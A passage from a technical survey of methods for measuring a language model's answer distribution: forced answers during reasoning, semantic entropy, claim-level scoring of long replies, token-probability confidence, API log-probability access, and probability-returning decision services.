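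Arzhantsev and colleagues approximate the sharpened distribution by sampling several chains and then writing a single answer, choosing each token by multiplying its probabilities across the chains. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 32 chains.

| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Python functions (HumanEval+) | Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
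| One sampled reply | 84.5% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Majority vote | 93.2% | 85.4% | 30.9% |
| Marginal sharpening | 92.4% | 87.8% | 34.3% |

Voting worked best on mathematics, where software can recognise equivalent answers. It helped little on programs, because two programs that do the same thing rarely have the same text.

The method is designed to find the best-supported answer, not to reproduce the model's answer distribution. With the ten chains above, multiplying the probabilities would favour A by about 96 million to one, so measuring the other 30% requires the unsharpened counts.

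### Forced answers before any reasoning

Sampling many reasoning chains takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a model's answers without reasoning were a good substitute. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis trained to forecast news events. The answers to the questions are a few words long, such as the name of an organisation. To make the model answer without reasoning, they gave it an empty reasoning section followed by the opening of its answer. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with free reasoning.

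The forced answer matched the most common free answer on 67% of the 302 test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets unlike the training data. Free reasoning was 1.9 percentage points more accurate on the test questions, and the gain was smaller on the other two sets.

They also read the probabilities of forced answers directly from the logits. These probabilities correlated almost perfectly (0.982) with the forced answers they had sampled, and they included plausible candidates that never appeared in 50 samples. This confirms that the logits can be used to measure the distribution of forced answers, but it is not evidence about the answers the model gives after reasoning.

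A further test kept the position of the answer fixed and changed only whether the model's own reasoning came before it. Reasoning raised the probability of the leading candidate on about two thirds of the questions. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in only 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins, and call forced answering a near-exact proxy for the model's committed answer. The similar accuracy supports this conclusion better than the answers do, since the top answer differed on a third of the questions. The earlier comparisons of first tokens with written text also found similar accuracy despite many changed answers. Some of the differences here must be noise, because ten runs don't always identify the most common answer when two are close. Even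 so, a researcher who used the forced answer to describe this model's forecasts would often be wrong about its top answer.

The spread of the forced answers is still useful for deciding where to use computation. The researchers took the eight most likely answer strings, rescaled their probabilities and calculated the entropy. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of the questions in the lowest-entropy third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest third. A simple classifier using such signals let the model skip its reasoning on some questions, which saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

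### Forced answers partway through a chain

An experimenter can also interrupt the reasoning partway through. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which the experimenter cuts the chain after each step, closes the reasoning section, adds the opening words of an answer and records how the model completes it. This produces a series of answers, each given after more of the reasoning, from none of it to the full chain.

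In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut each reasoning chain at its paragraph breaks, read the logits of the four answer letters and rescaled them. They then checked how well the most likely letter predicted the model's answer at the end of the same chain.

The forced answer settles earlier on some kinds of questions than on others. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, the forced answer predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that need several steps of reasoning, its accuracy at predicting the final answer started near chance and improved gradually. A reading taken without reasoning therefore predicts a reasoning model's answers much better on recall questions than on questions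 that need several steps.

Good agreement at this stage still doesn't show how other chains would answer. In the ten-chain example, an answer forced just before the end of each chain would match that chain's final letter every time, and the model would assign that letter a probability of about 99%.

### Sampling continuations instead of forcing an answer

Researchers can also cut a chain partway and let the model continue from there. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the answer distribution at each point in a chain as how often the model would give each final answer if it continued reasoning from that point. The probability of each answer is again a sum over chains, but only over those that share the same beginning.

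This distribution is the full answer distribution before any reasoning, and the label probability after a given chain once that chain is complete. In the example, it would start at 70/30 in every run and move to nearly 100% for A in seven chains and for B in three. At any point in between, its average over all possible chains is 70/30, by the rules of conditional probability. It can therefore become more concentrated on one answer within a chain while the full answer distribution stays the same.

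This rule need not hold for forced answers. A model could assign answer A a probability of 95% when forced to answer immediately and still end with A in only 70% of its reasoning chains.

The researchers tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. For each question, they sampled one chain, stopped at every 16th token and generated 16 continuations from each stop. A chain of 240 tokens takes 256 continuations, and the researchers acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation.

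Some chains reached the same final answer, or had similar entropy throughout, even though their answer probabilities changed in very different ways. For example, a shift from 70/30 to 30/70 between two answers changes which one leads but leaves the entropy at 0.61 nats. In some runs the correct answer led at first and then permanently lost its lead, while in others it trailed and recovered. Instruction-tuned models spread their probability over fewer answers than base models, changed their leading answer less often and settled on one earlier.

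Sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate at each stop, with a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. If the true distribution is 55/45 between two answers, the less likely one appears more often about 26% of the time, and the two tie another 18% of the time. Some of the recorded switches in the leading answer could therefore be sampling noise. The chains were also limited to 600 tokens, and most of the models were not reasoning models, so the results may not apply to chains of many thousands of tokens.

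*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) proposes a version that takes less compute, for judging reliability. It cuts each chain once and regenerates the ending, often only once. The original answer is more likely to reappear when it is correct, so the method gives more weight to chains that reach the same answer again. One new ending isn't enough to estimate a distribution, but the model never has to answer before it has finished reasoning.

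### What a forced answer measures

A forced answer might show which answer the model was leaning toward when the experimenter interrupted it. It might also show how the model behaves when it has to answer in the middle of its reasoning, a situation that rarely or never occurred in training. The evidence suggests that forced answers reflect some of both.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) supports the first reading. It generated four new continuations from each of 379 points where a chain already held a correct answer. At 348 of these points (92%), all four continuations kept the answer. Sampling the forced answer instead of taking the most likely one changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. When a shortened chain also produced an answer without the forcing text, the two answers were either both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. The paper takes this to mean that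 the forcing text matters little. But a mismatch in one case in seven is sizeable when measuring a distribution, and the 85.7% figure counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

The same work shows that the last few words before a forced answer can easily change it. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct in only 32.2% of cases and repeated the inserted answer in 64.4%. A model that was not forced to answer could have checked the claim first.

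Other results fit the second reading. Boppana and colleagues also tested two smaller models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, forced answers became worse at predicting the final answer in the second half of the chain, when the model should have been closest to its conclusion. They suggest that the forced answer may depend too heavily on whatever calculation was interrupted. For the smallest model, they suspect that ending the reasoning abruptly leads to text unlike what the model would normally write.

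*OS-Pruner* (2026), which studies how to shorten chains of thought, stopped models' reasoning early but let them write their answers freely. Two 7-billion-parameter models continued reasoning in the answer section, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only a final answer, as instructed. Forcing the first two models to answer with a letter replaces reasoning they would otherwise have done, so the forced letter is a poor measure of how they respond to an early stop.

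A researcher who wants to use forced answers as a shortcut can test them on a sample of the questions. The test is to let the model reason in full about 50 times per question, count how often it gives each answer, and compare those counts with the forced probabilities. For reasoning models whose providers withhold log-probabilities, only the counts are available. If a product runs with reasoning switched off, the test is unnecessary because its users get the forced answer.

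## Tests of substitutes for long answers

Counting final letters works for a reasoning model because letters are easy to compare. When each reply is an explanation, someone first has to decide which replies give the same answer. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, as well as methods that need less computation and read token probabilities from a small part of the reply. Most of their tests measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than how well it measures how often a model gives each answer.

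### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which is the spread of a model's sampled answers after software groups the answers that mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a revised version in the journal *Nature*. In its simplest form, the method has five steps:

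1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each further answer with one member of every existing group. A second model judges whether each answer implies the other, given the question.
4. If the implication holds in both directions, add the answer to that group. If the answer fits no group, start a new one.
5. Take each group's share of the answers as its probability p, and calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

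The judge has to see the question because the word "Canberra" implies nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" it means the same as "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to that question, and they fall into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Answers | Share | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "It's Canberra."; "The capital is Canberra." | 6 | 60% | 0.31 |
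| Sydney | "Sydney."; "Australia's capital is Sydney." | 3 | 30% | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | "That would be Melbourne." | 1 | 10% | 0.23 |
| Total | | 10 | 100% | 0.90 |

If six of ten sampled answers say Canberra, three say Sydney and one says something else, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, compared with 2.30 if all ten are counted as separate strings. It would also be 0.90 if six said Sydney and three said Canberra, so it doesn't show which answer is most common. An experimenter who wants the answer distribution should report each answer's share of the samples. With ten samples, a share of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

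The standard version of the method adds up the sequence probabilities of the sampled strings in each group, instead of counting the strings. Farquhar and colleagues normalise these probabilities for length and rescale the totals. They developed the counting version for GPT-4, which did not return token probabilities at the time, and found that it performed about as well. Counting is also better for estimating an answer distribution, for the same reason as with chains of thought.

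### The original results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open base models from 2022. With ten answers per question, the 30-billion-parameter model gave an average of 1.89 distinct answers to the TriviaQA questions it got right and 3.89 to those it got wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Counting the distinct answers scored 0.79.

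A sampling temperature of 0.5 gave the best predictions of error, but the sampled shares then describe the model only at that setting.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions that the models answered in one sentence. Its average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy over raw strings and 0.698 for P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use semantic entropy as a baseline.

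The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. It can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. This isn't a defect when measuring the model's answer distribution, because the distribution has zero entropy if the model always answers "Sydney".

### When the judge of meaning is wrong

Kuhn and colleagues compared their judge, a small model trained to detect implication, with human labels for 300 answers. Its output matched the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on a set of questions about short passages.

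Judges of this kind do much worse on harder pairs. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common judges on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Implication models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a long sentence with the same content. Sentence encoders, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact.

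Either error can change the result considerably. If the judge splits the six Canberra answers into groups of four and two, the entropy in the example rises from 0.90 to 1.28. If it merges Sydney with Canberra, the entropy falls to 0.33 and the leading answer appears to have 90% of the samples. Drawing more samples doesn't remove the error if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that reads the question together with each answer. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, had another model mark them right or wrong, and trained the replacement to place right answers close together and wrong ones further away. Substituting it into existing methods improved 120 of 126 test results. The best combination had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method.

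The training data contain no labels for pairs of wrong answers, which may or may not agree. All right answers to a question are also counted as meaning the same thing. Neither is a serious problem for detecting factual errors. But an opinion question has no right answers, so the judge would need separate testing before being used to group opinions.

### How finely to group

Even a method that judges meaning perfectly needs a rule for when a difference in detail makes two answers different. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 sometimes gave the launch date of a British television service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The software put the two versions in separate groups and so wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

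Dong and colleagues address this with a graph of which answers imply which others. A specific answer receives its own probability plus that of every more general answer it implies. Suppose five of ten answers are "1998", three are "1 October 1998" and two are "1999". Ordinary grouping gives shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and an entropy of 1.03. Their method adds the 50% for "1998" to the 30% for "1 October 1998", leaving shares of 80% and 20% and an entropy of 0.50. It then increases this score if the remaining answers contradict each other, as they do here, which doubles it to 1.00. Without the two "1999" answers, the score would be zero.

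The method improved AUROC over semantic entropy by up to 7.1 points, and the gain tended to be larger on question sets where more answers implied one another. It had the best result in about half of the 96 combinations of model, test and measure.

For an answer distribution, however, the 80% is misleading, because the model named the exact date in only 30% of replies. The experimenter has to decide which distinctions matter before grouping the replies. The first two groups belong together if the question is about the year, but if it is about the date, "1998" is an incomplete answer and needs its own category.

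### Answers that never appear in the sample

An answer with a true share of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. This doesn't bias the counted share of any answer the experimenter specified in advance, because the misses and occasional high counts cancel out over many repetitions. But ten samples do underestimate the entropy, by about 0.1 on average for an answer distribution of 60/30/10.

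*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares counting-based semantic entropy at sample sizes from 5 to 100 with a reference value from 100 samples. At the sizes researchers typically use, the estimates were too low. Corrections rely on an estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all the answers that haven't appeared. One standard estimate is the share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. In the Canberra example, that is 10%, from the single Melbourne answer.

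Such corrections can also overestimate the entropy. For three questions put to Google's Gemma 3 12B, a very rare answer appeared among the first ten samples, and the corrected entropy was about ten times the reference value. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another correction for small samples, also based on the missing mass.

Rare answers and an unreliable judge make each other's effects worse. If a judge wrongly separates one answer in twenty from its group, the results will contain small false groups that look like real answers with a 5% share. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) proves that, for a judge with known error rates, the difficulty of estimating the entropy depends on how many of the meanings can be rare.

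### Splitting a long answer into claims

Two long replies, such as biographies or explanations, can agree on some claims and disagree on others. If the judge groups two replies only when each fully implies the other, nearly every long reply ends up in its own group. Researchers therefore split the text into short claims and score each one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 little-known people. A model extracted 150 claims, of which 45 were wrong. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. They didn't simply regenerate each sentence because one attempt might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The test took 2,700 short answers, or about 129 per biography. The researchers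 identified poorly targeted questions as the main source of error.

In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) argue that comparing long replies can miss errors because a model tends to keep its text consistent. In their example, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents biographical details to match. Several sampled biographies repeat the mistake, but the model gives inconsistent answers when asked only about the profession.

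The method samples five long replies and splits them into claims. The model then writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question several times in a new session, without seeing the original text. Token probabilities are usable for answers this short, but the final score doesn't use them. It combines the share of long replies that support the claim with a measure of how far the short answers contradict that claim and earlier claims.

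The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong claims with five open models. FActScore contains biographies, many of obscure people, and LongFact covers more popular topics.

| Score | FActScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the claim's tokens in the long reply | 0.620 | 0.552 |
| Highest token entropy in the claim | 0.638 | 0.543 |
| Token entropy of the short answers | 0.722 | 0.601 |
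| Share of long replies that support the claim | 0.853 | 0.726 |
| Full method | 0.887 | 0.742 |

Turning a long text into short answers made token probabilities more informative on average, but not for every model. For Llama 3.3 on the biographies, token probabilities from the short answers scored 0.633, while the highest token entropy in the long reply scored 0.672. Counting how many replies support a claim worked far better than any of the token scores.

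*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared simple support counts with question-based scores, scores that match claims across replies, and measures taken from graphs of claims and replies. Here too, the simple counts, which check each claim directly against the other replies, worked at least as well as the more complex claim-level methods. Scoring claims usually worked better than scoring whole sentences, which often contain several claims.

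These results don't rule out a modest gain from questioning, since Fan and colleagues used it alongside the support count, not alone. The gain was 0.034 on the biographies and 0.016 on the other topics. With GPT-4o, the method produced 9,035 claims, 20,387 questions and 61,161 short answers from 485 replies, about 126 short answers per reply. It used about 47% more tokens than a graph-based alternative.

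The two approaches also measure different things. The support count estimates how often a claim appears in the model's long texts, although with five replies the standard error can reach 22 percentage points. The short answers show how the model responds when asked about that point separately. In the example of the historical figure, the wrong profession might appear in every biography but in only half of the short answers. Both rates would be correct, but the short-answer rate would not describe the biographies.

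To count support for a claim, one must decide how to treat replies that don't mention it. Suppose four of ten replies state a claim, one contradicts it and five are silent. Then 40% of the replies support the claim, 90% don't contradict it, and 80% of those that address it agree with it. Bouchard and colleagues tested scores based on each of these ways of counting. The 40% measures how often the model includes the claim in a reply, while the 80% is closer to how often it supports the claim when it addresses the subject.

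Splitting replies into claims doesn't produce a distribution over whole explanations. Dong and colleagues describe two obstacles to extending their logical graphs to long text. The first is matching claims across replies, because one reply may split a point that another merges or restates. The second is assigning probabilities, because a sequence's probability depends too much on its length and wording to give a hypothesis of several sentences a stable value.

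Counting replies can get around the second obstacle but not the first, which also takes many comparisons to deal with. GPT-4o's replies in Fan and colleagues' test contained about 19 claims each, so ten replies would contain about 190 claims and almost 18,000 pairs to compare. Checking each claim in one reply against the other nine replies takes only 171 comparisons, but misses claims that appear only in those nine.

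### Asking a closed question about a finished text

An experimenter can also let the model write its explanation and then ask a question about it that has a one-token answer. The first-token method works on that answer, has high coverage and needs only one prediction. The meaning of the probability depends on the question.

One substitute is to ask a model whether the text is true. Farquhar and colleagues tested two versions of this on the claims from the biographies. The simpler one asked GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. The other was a form of P(True) that first showed the model several alternative answers. GPT-4 didn't return token probabilities, so they asked the P(True) question ten times and counted the answers. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both methods, but when a system discarded at least the most doubtful 20% of claims, the remaining claims were slightly more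 accurate with P(True).

Asking a model whether a text is true doesn't measure how often the model would write it. Suppose a model argues for "yes" in 80% of its explanations and for "no" in 20%, but when asked whether an explanation is true, it accepts either kind 90% of the time. Its judgments don't reveal the 80/20 split. They can also depend on who appears to have written the text, as in the earlier tests where moving an answer into the model's own turn raised P(True).

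A better question for this purpose is "Which option does this explanation support?" The probabilities then measure how clearly one text supports each option. The experimenter still has to sample many explanations and average the results to estimate the answer distribution. Reading errors carry over into the average. If the reader picks the wrong option for 5% of the explanations supporting each of two options, a true share of 80% is measured as 77%.

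This reduces each explanation to one label. Two replies that support "yes" for opposite reasons get the same label. Further closed questions can recover the reasons, but only those the experimenter thought to ask about.

### Choosing which tokens to read

Sampling ten replies costs about ten times as much as writing one, so researchers have looked for a few tokens in a single reply that carry most of the information. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested the first token of the answer itself, after skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They take the 100 likeliest tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities, and calculate

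confidence = 1 − entropy / ln 100

The result is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. If three names had 60%, 30% and 10% of the probability, the result would be about 0.8.

The study tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. For comparison, it sampled ten more replies per question and counted how many agreed with the model's main answer.

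| Measure | Replies needed | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.791 |
| Agreement on the first word | 11 | 0.752 |
| Confidence the model states as a number | 1 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence outperformed agreement in meaning in all six combinations of model and test, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Gabriel and Wang therefore describe the two measures as matching. Combining the two measures raised the average AUROC by only 0.021.

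Part of the advantage of token probabilities may come from their finer resolution. Agreement among ten replies can take only 11 values, so many questions tie, while a token probability can take any value between 0 and 1. The first-word results support this explanation, since sampling the first word ten times gave a much lower score than reading its probabilities directly.

The method suits questions whose answer is a name, because different names usually begin with different tokens. But it misses uncertainty between two people with the same first name, and it can't detect an error that the model makes with high probability. Gabriel and Wang warn that the results may not extend to long texts.

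*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested a different choice of tokens. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model answered questions in a fixed format, with a short answer in one field and a more detailed one in another. The average log-probability of the short answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the average over the whole reply, including the formatting.

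Averaging log-probabilities over a long reply hides the tokens that matter, as with the single "not" in the earlier example, and can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the answer takes up three tokens of a 60-token reply, and those three have an average log-probability of −0.1 when the model is confident and −1.0 when it is not. If the other 57 tokens average −0.11 in the confident reply and −0.05 in the other, the averages over the whole reply are −0.110 and −0.098, so the confident reply scores lower.

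Even with the right tokens, the score isn't good enough for every use. A system that had to keep its automated answers 95% accurate could accept at most 15.4% of answers using the short-answer score, compared with 62.1% using a small classifier that read the model's internal state. On six other sets of questions, the figures fell to 0.3% and 20.7%. The classifier also needs access to the model and a large set of graded answers for training.

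The study used only one small model, and almost all the answers came from SQuAD, a reading test whose answers appear in the passage provided. The comparison between token spans is still useful because both scores came from the same replies. For a long reply, an experimenter can ask for the conclusion in a separate field and use only the log-probabilities of those tokens. If the explanation comes first, these log-probabilities are conditional on it, just as a reasoning model's final answer letter is conditional on its reasoning.

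### How early errors affect later text

Most tests on long answers use a model to split the text and judge each claim, so the judge's mistakes affect how accurate a score appears. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this with SALT, a benchmark of tasks that each have one correct long answer. Its six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of computer programs and swapping each letter in a DNA sequence for its partner. Software checks every unit of the answer, such as one number in a matrix, against the known solution.

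Across more than 50 models, units near the start of an answer were more often right than later ones. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. This doesn't prove that one error causes another, because hard problems produce errors throughout. The scoring also compares units by position, so a single skipped letter can make every later letter count as wrong.

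To test for a causal effect in the DNA task, the researchers edited the model's earlier output, either adding or correcting errors, and had the model generate the next letter again. Each letter's correct partner depends only on the input, so the edits didn't change the right answer. Adding errors made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting them made it more likely to be right, but by a smaller amount. The overall accuracy of the earlier text mattered about twice as much as the accuracy of the last ten letters. Length separately reduced accuracy, but 95% of that decline had occurred by about 67 letters.

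These edits show a problem with reading token probabilities late in a long answer. Each probability is conditional on the text before it, including any mistakes. A claim can have a probability of 95% after a false premise but be rare in replies that don't begin with that premise. To find how often the model makes the claim, the experimenter has to sample new replies from the beginning.

Token probabilities were often poor at locating errors within an answer. For many models, the AUROC for units within the same answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. When results were pooled over all answers, scores for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, worked significantly better than scores for single units. The sum of a unit's log-probabilities best separated right units from wrong ones, which is consistent with a benchmark where only one string is correct, so probability isn't split among alternative wordings.

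Compared with similar models or prompts without it, reasoning raised the share of correct units by 78.2% but made the ranking worse, lowering AUROC by 23.3%, both in relative terms. The researchers scored only the final answers, where a model may copy a wrong number from its reasoning with a probability close to 1.

SALT's strict format makes its correctness labels reliable but limits what its results show about explanations. Each position in a matrix has one correct value, while the points in an explanation can come in any order, and some can be left out. A score that works well on SALT therefore still needs testing on free text, where grouping answers and judging their meaning are again problems.

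## What commercial services let users measure

An experimenter can read token probabilities only if the service returns them. A company that runs a model on its own servers decides what users can see, and may decide differently for each new model.

### Access to log-probabilities

OpenAI returns no log-probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model when it came out on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's developer *Changelog* (2026), users also can't set the temperature or the nucleus sampling threshold, or turn off the model's reasoning. As official documentation, the changelog is strong evidence of how the service worked at release. For other models, published experiments show what researchers could obtain at the time.

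| Model | What users could read | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No log-probabilities | Official documentation, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | At least the 5 likeliest tokens | Montero-Porras and colleagues' experiments, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | The 20 likeliest tokens | Experiments in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, 2026 |
| Claude Opus and Haiku (Anthropic) | No log-probabilities reported | Meister and colleagues' experiments, 2024 |
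| Open-weight models | Every logit | Anyone can check |

When OpenAI returns log-probabilities, it lists at most 20 tokens per position. Its changelog entries for four other GPT-6 models (GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra) don't mention log-probabilities, so a developer needs to make a test call to find out whether those models return them.

OpenAI has also changed how much its models reason by default. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, answers without reasoning unless the user asks for it, while GPT-5.5, from April 2026, reasons at a medium level. An experimenter who switches from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 without setting the level therefore goes from measuring forced answers to measuring answers after a chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra only gives answers after reasoning.

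Counting replies still works when a service hides its log-probabilities. The counts describe the model at whatever settings the company has chosen, which is what users get. In the earlier example, a standard error of 5 percentage points required 420,000 tokens per question. At the prices OpenAI set in September 2026, those tokens would cost $4.20 with GPT-6 Sol and $0.21 with the smaller GPT-6 Luna, excluding the prompts. Asking all 1,498 Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues used would cost about $6,300 with Sol or $315 with Luna.

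The table's evidence for Google and Anthropic covers only particular models at particular times. Google returned log-probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, but it may not do so for newer Gemini models. Companies have a reason to restrict access to log-probabilities, which can expose proprietary details of a model.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have no such limits. NOT JEV's *Decision model in your browser* runs models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the user's computer. The user enters a question and up to 20 options, and the software applies the softmax function to the logits of the option letters alone. Its developers warn that these probabilities are not calibrated confidence and leave out other answers to which the model might assign a higher probability. With an open-weight model, a programmer can solve this coverage problem by also reading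 the logits for the rest of the vocabulary.

The same software can make the model write its probabilities as text, so users can compare the two methods on one model. The downloads are quantized, which means they store each parameter with fewer digits to save space. Quantization can change the probabilities, so those measured on a quantized model may differ from the original model's.

### Why repeated calls give slightly different numbers

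Rounding can cause the fluctuations that Chauvin and colleagues found in GPT-4.1's log-probabilities. Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A large model performs billions of such operations to calculate its logits.

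The number of requests a server processes in one batch can change how the hardware splits up a long sum, and therefore the order of the additions. So the same prompt can get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times, even with the same model parameters.

New software can have a similar effect. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its parameters, and this kind of optimization can change the order of arithmetic operations. Different hardware can too, so experimenters should keep the service tier and processing region fixed where the company lets them choose.

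These variations matter most when the measured difference is small. Suppose option A has a log-probability of −0.36 with one prompt and −0.40 with another, which correspond to probabilities of 69.8% and 67.0%. If single calls vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two calls has a standard error of 0.07, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be noise. Averaging 50 calls for each prompt reduces the standard error to 0.01, a quarter of the gap. Alternating the two prompts also helps, since a busy server could otherwise affect one more than the other.

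Large effects need less care because rounding is unlikely to explain them. For example, Montero-Porras and colleagues found a rise from 27% to 88% with GPT-5.4.

Rounding can also change written replies. If two tokens have probabilities of 40.1% and 40.0%, a tiny change can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other one. All the later text can differ, including the conclusion. A temperature of zero therefore doesn't guarantee identical replies from a commercial service.

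Repeated calls can't correct for the model changing during an experiment. OpenAI's name "chat-latest" refers to the latest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI released or updated the model behind it five times between May and October 2026. A survey that used this name on October 6 and October 8 could have combined answers from two models. Fixed names are safer, but bugs can affect them too. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images, and advised developers to rerun affected evaluations.

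### Models that return probabilities instead of text

A decision model returns probabilities over options that the user supplies. TypeSafe AI announced one called Jev on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). OpenAI released a beta version of its Decisions API on October 6 and the general version on October 22. Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 the same month. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a model for sorting, prioritizing and checking information.

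The user sends material, such as a customer's message, with one or more questions about it. Both Jev and the Decisions API offer three types of question. The table's descriptions come from Willison (2026), *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, and *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a news report of the company's announcement.

| Question | Name in Jev | Name at OpenAI | What the service returns |
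|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | Noul (short for Bernoulli) | Predicate | A probability between 0 and 1 |
| Which option fits? | Choice | Choice | Jev: a probability for every option and a confidence score. OpenAI: one of the options |
| How high does this rate? | Score | Score | A rating against levels that the user defines |

Jev's choice question is the most useful of these for measuring a distribution because it covers every option. A rating can hide the spread. If a score on a scale from 1 to 5 is a probability-weighted average, a 3 could mean that all the probability is on 3, or that half is on 1 and half on 5.

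Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, published a response from OpenAI's service to the question of whether a photograph with the file name "two-pelicans" contained any mammals.

```
{"type": "predicate", "name": "evaluation", "probability": 0.0}
```

A softmax never gives exactly zero, so if this number came from one, the service or Willison's software must have rounded it. Such rounding removes information needed to study rare answers, because 0.0 could mean a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

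### What is known about their design

The companies have said more about what their services do than about how they work. TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. OpenAI says in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) that it built the service with GPT-6 Luna for questions with "bounded answers". According to the company, the service responds up to ten times faster than Luna does through OpenAI's ordinary interface.

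Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, tried to infer Jev's design from 10,000 calls to the service. Hume varied the length of the input and the order of the questions, and looked for patterns in how long Jev took to respond. The proposed design works as follows:

1. Jev processes the shared material once and stores the intermediate results.
2. Each question gets a separate branch, which combines the question and its options with those stored results. The branches can't see one another.
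3. A small function at the end of each branch turns the result directly into probabilities. The model never writes any text.

Sharing the material saves a lot of computation. With a 5,000-token document and 50 questions, the proposed design processes the document once, while separate requests would process it 50 times, or 250,000 tokens.

Hume calls the work speculative. The evidence is stronger for shared processing and direct probabilities than for the proposal's claim that only some of the model's parameters are active for any one input. The conclusions apply only to Jev, and OpenAI may have built its service differently.

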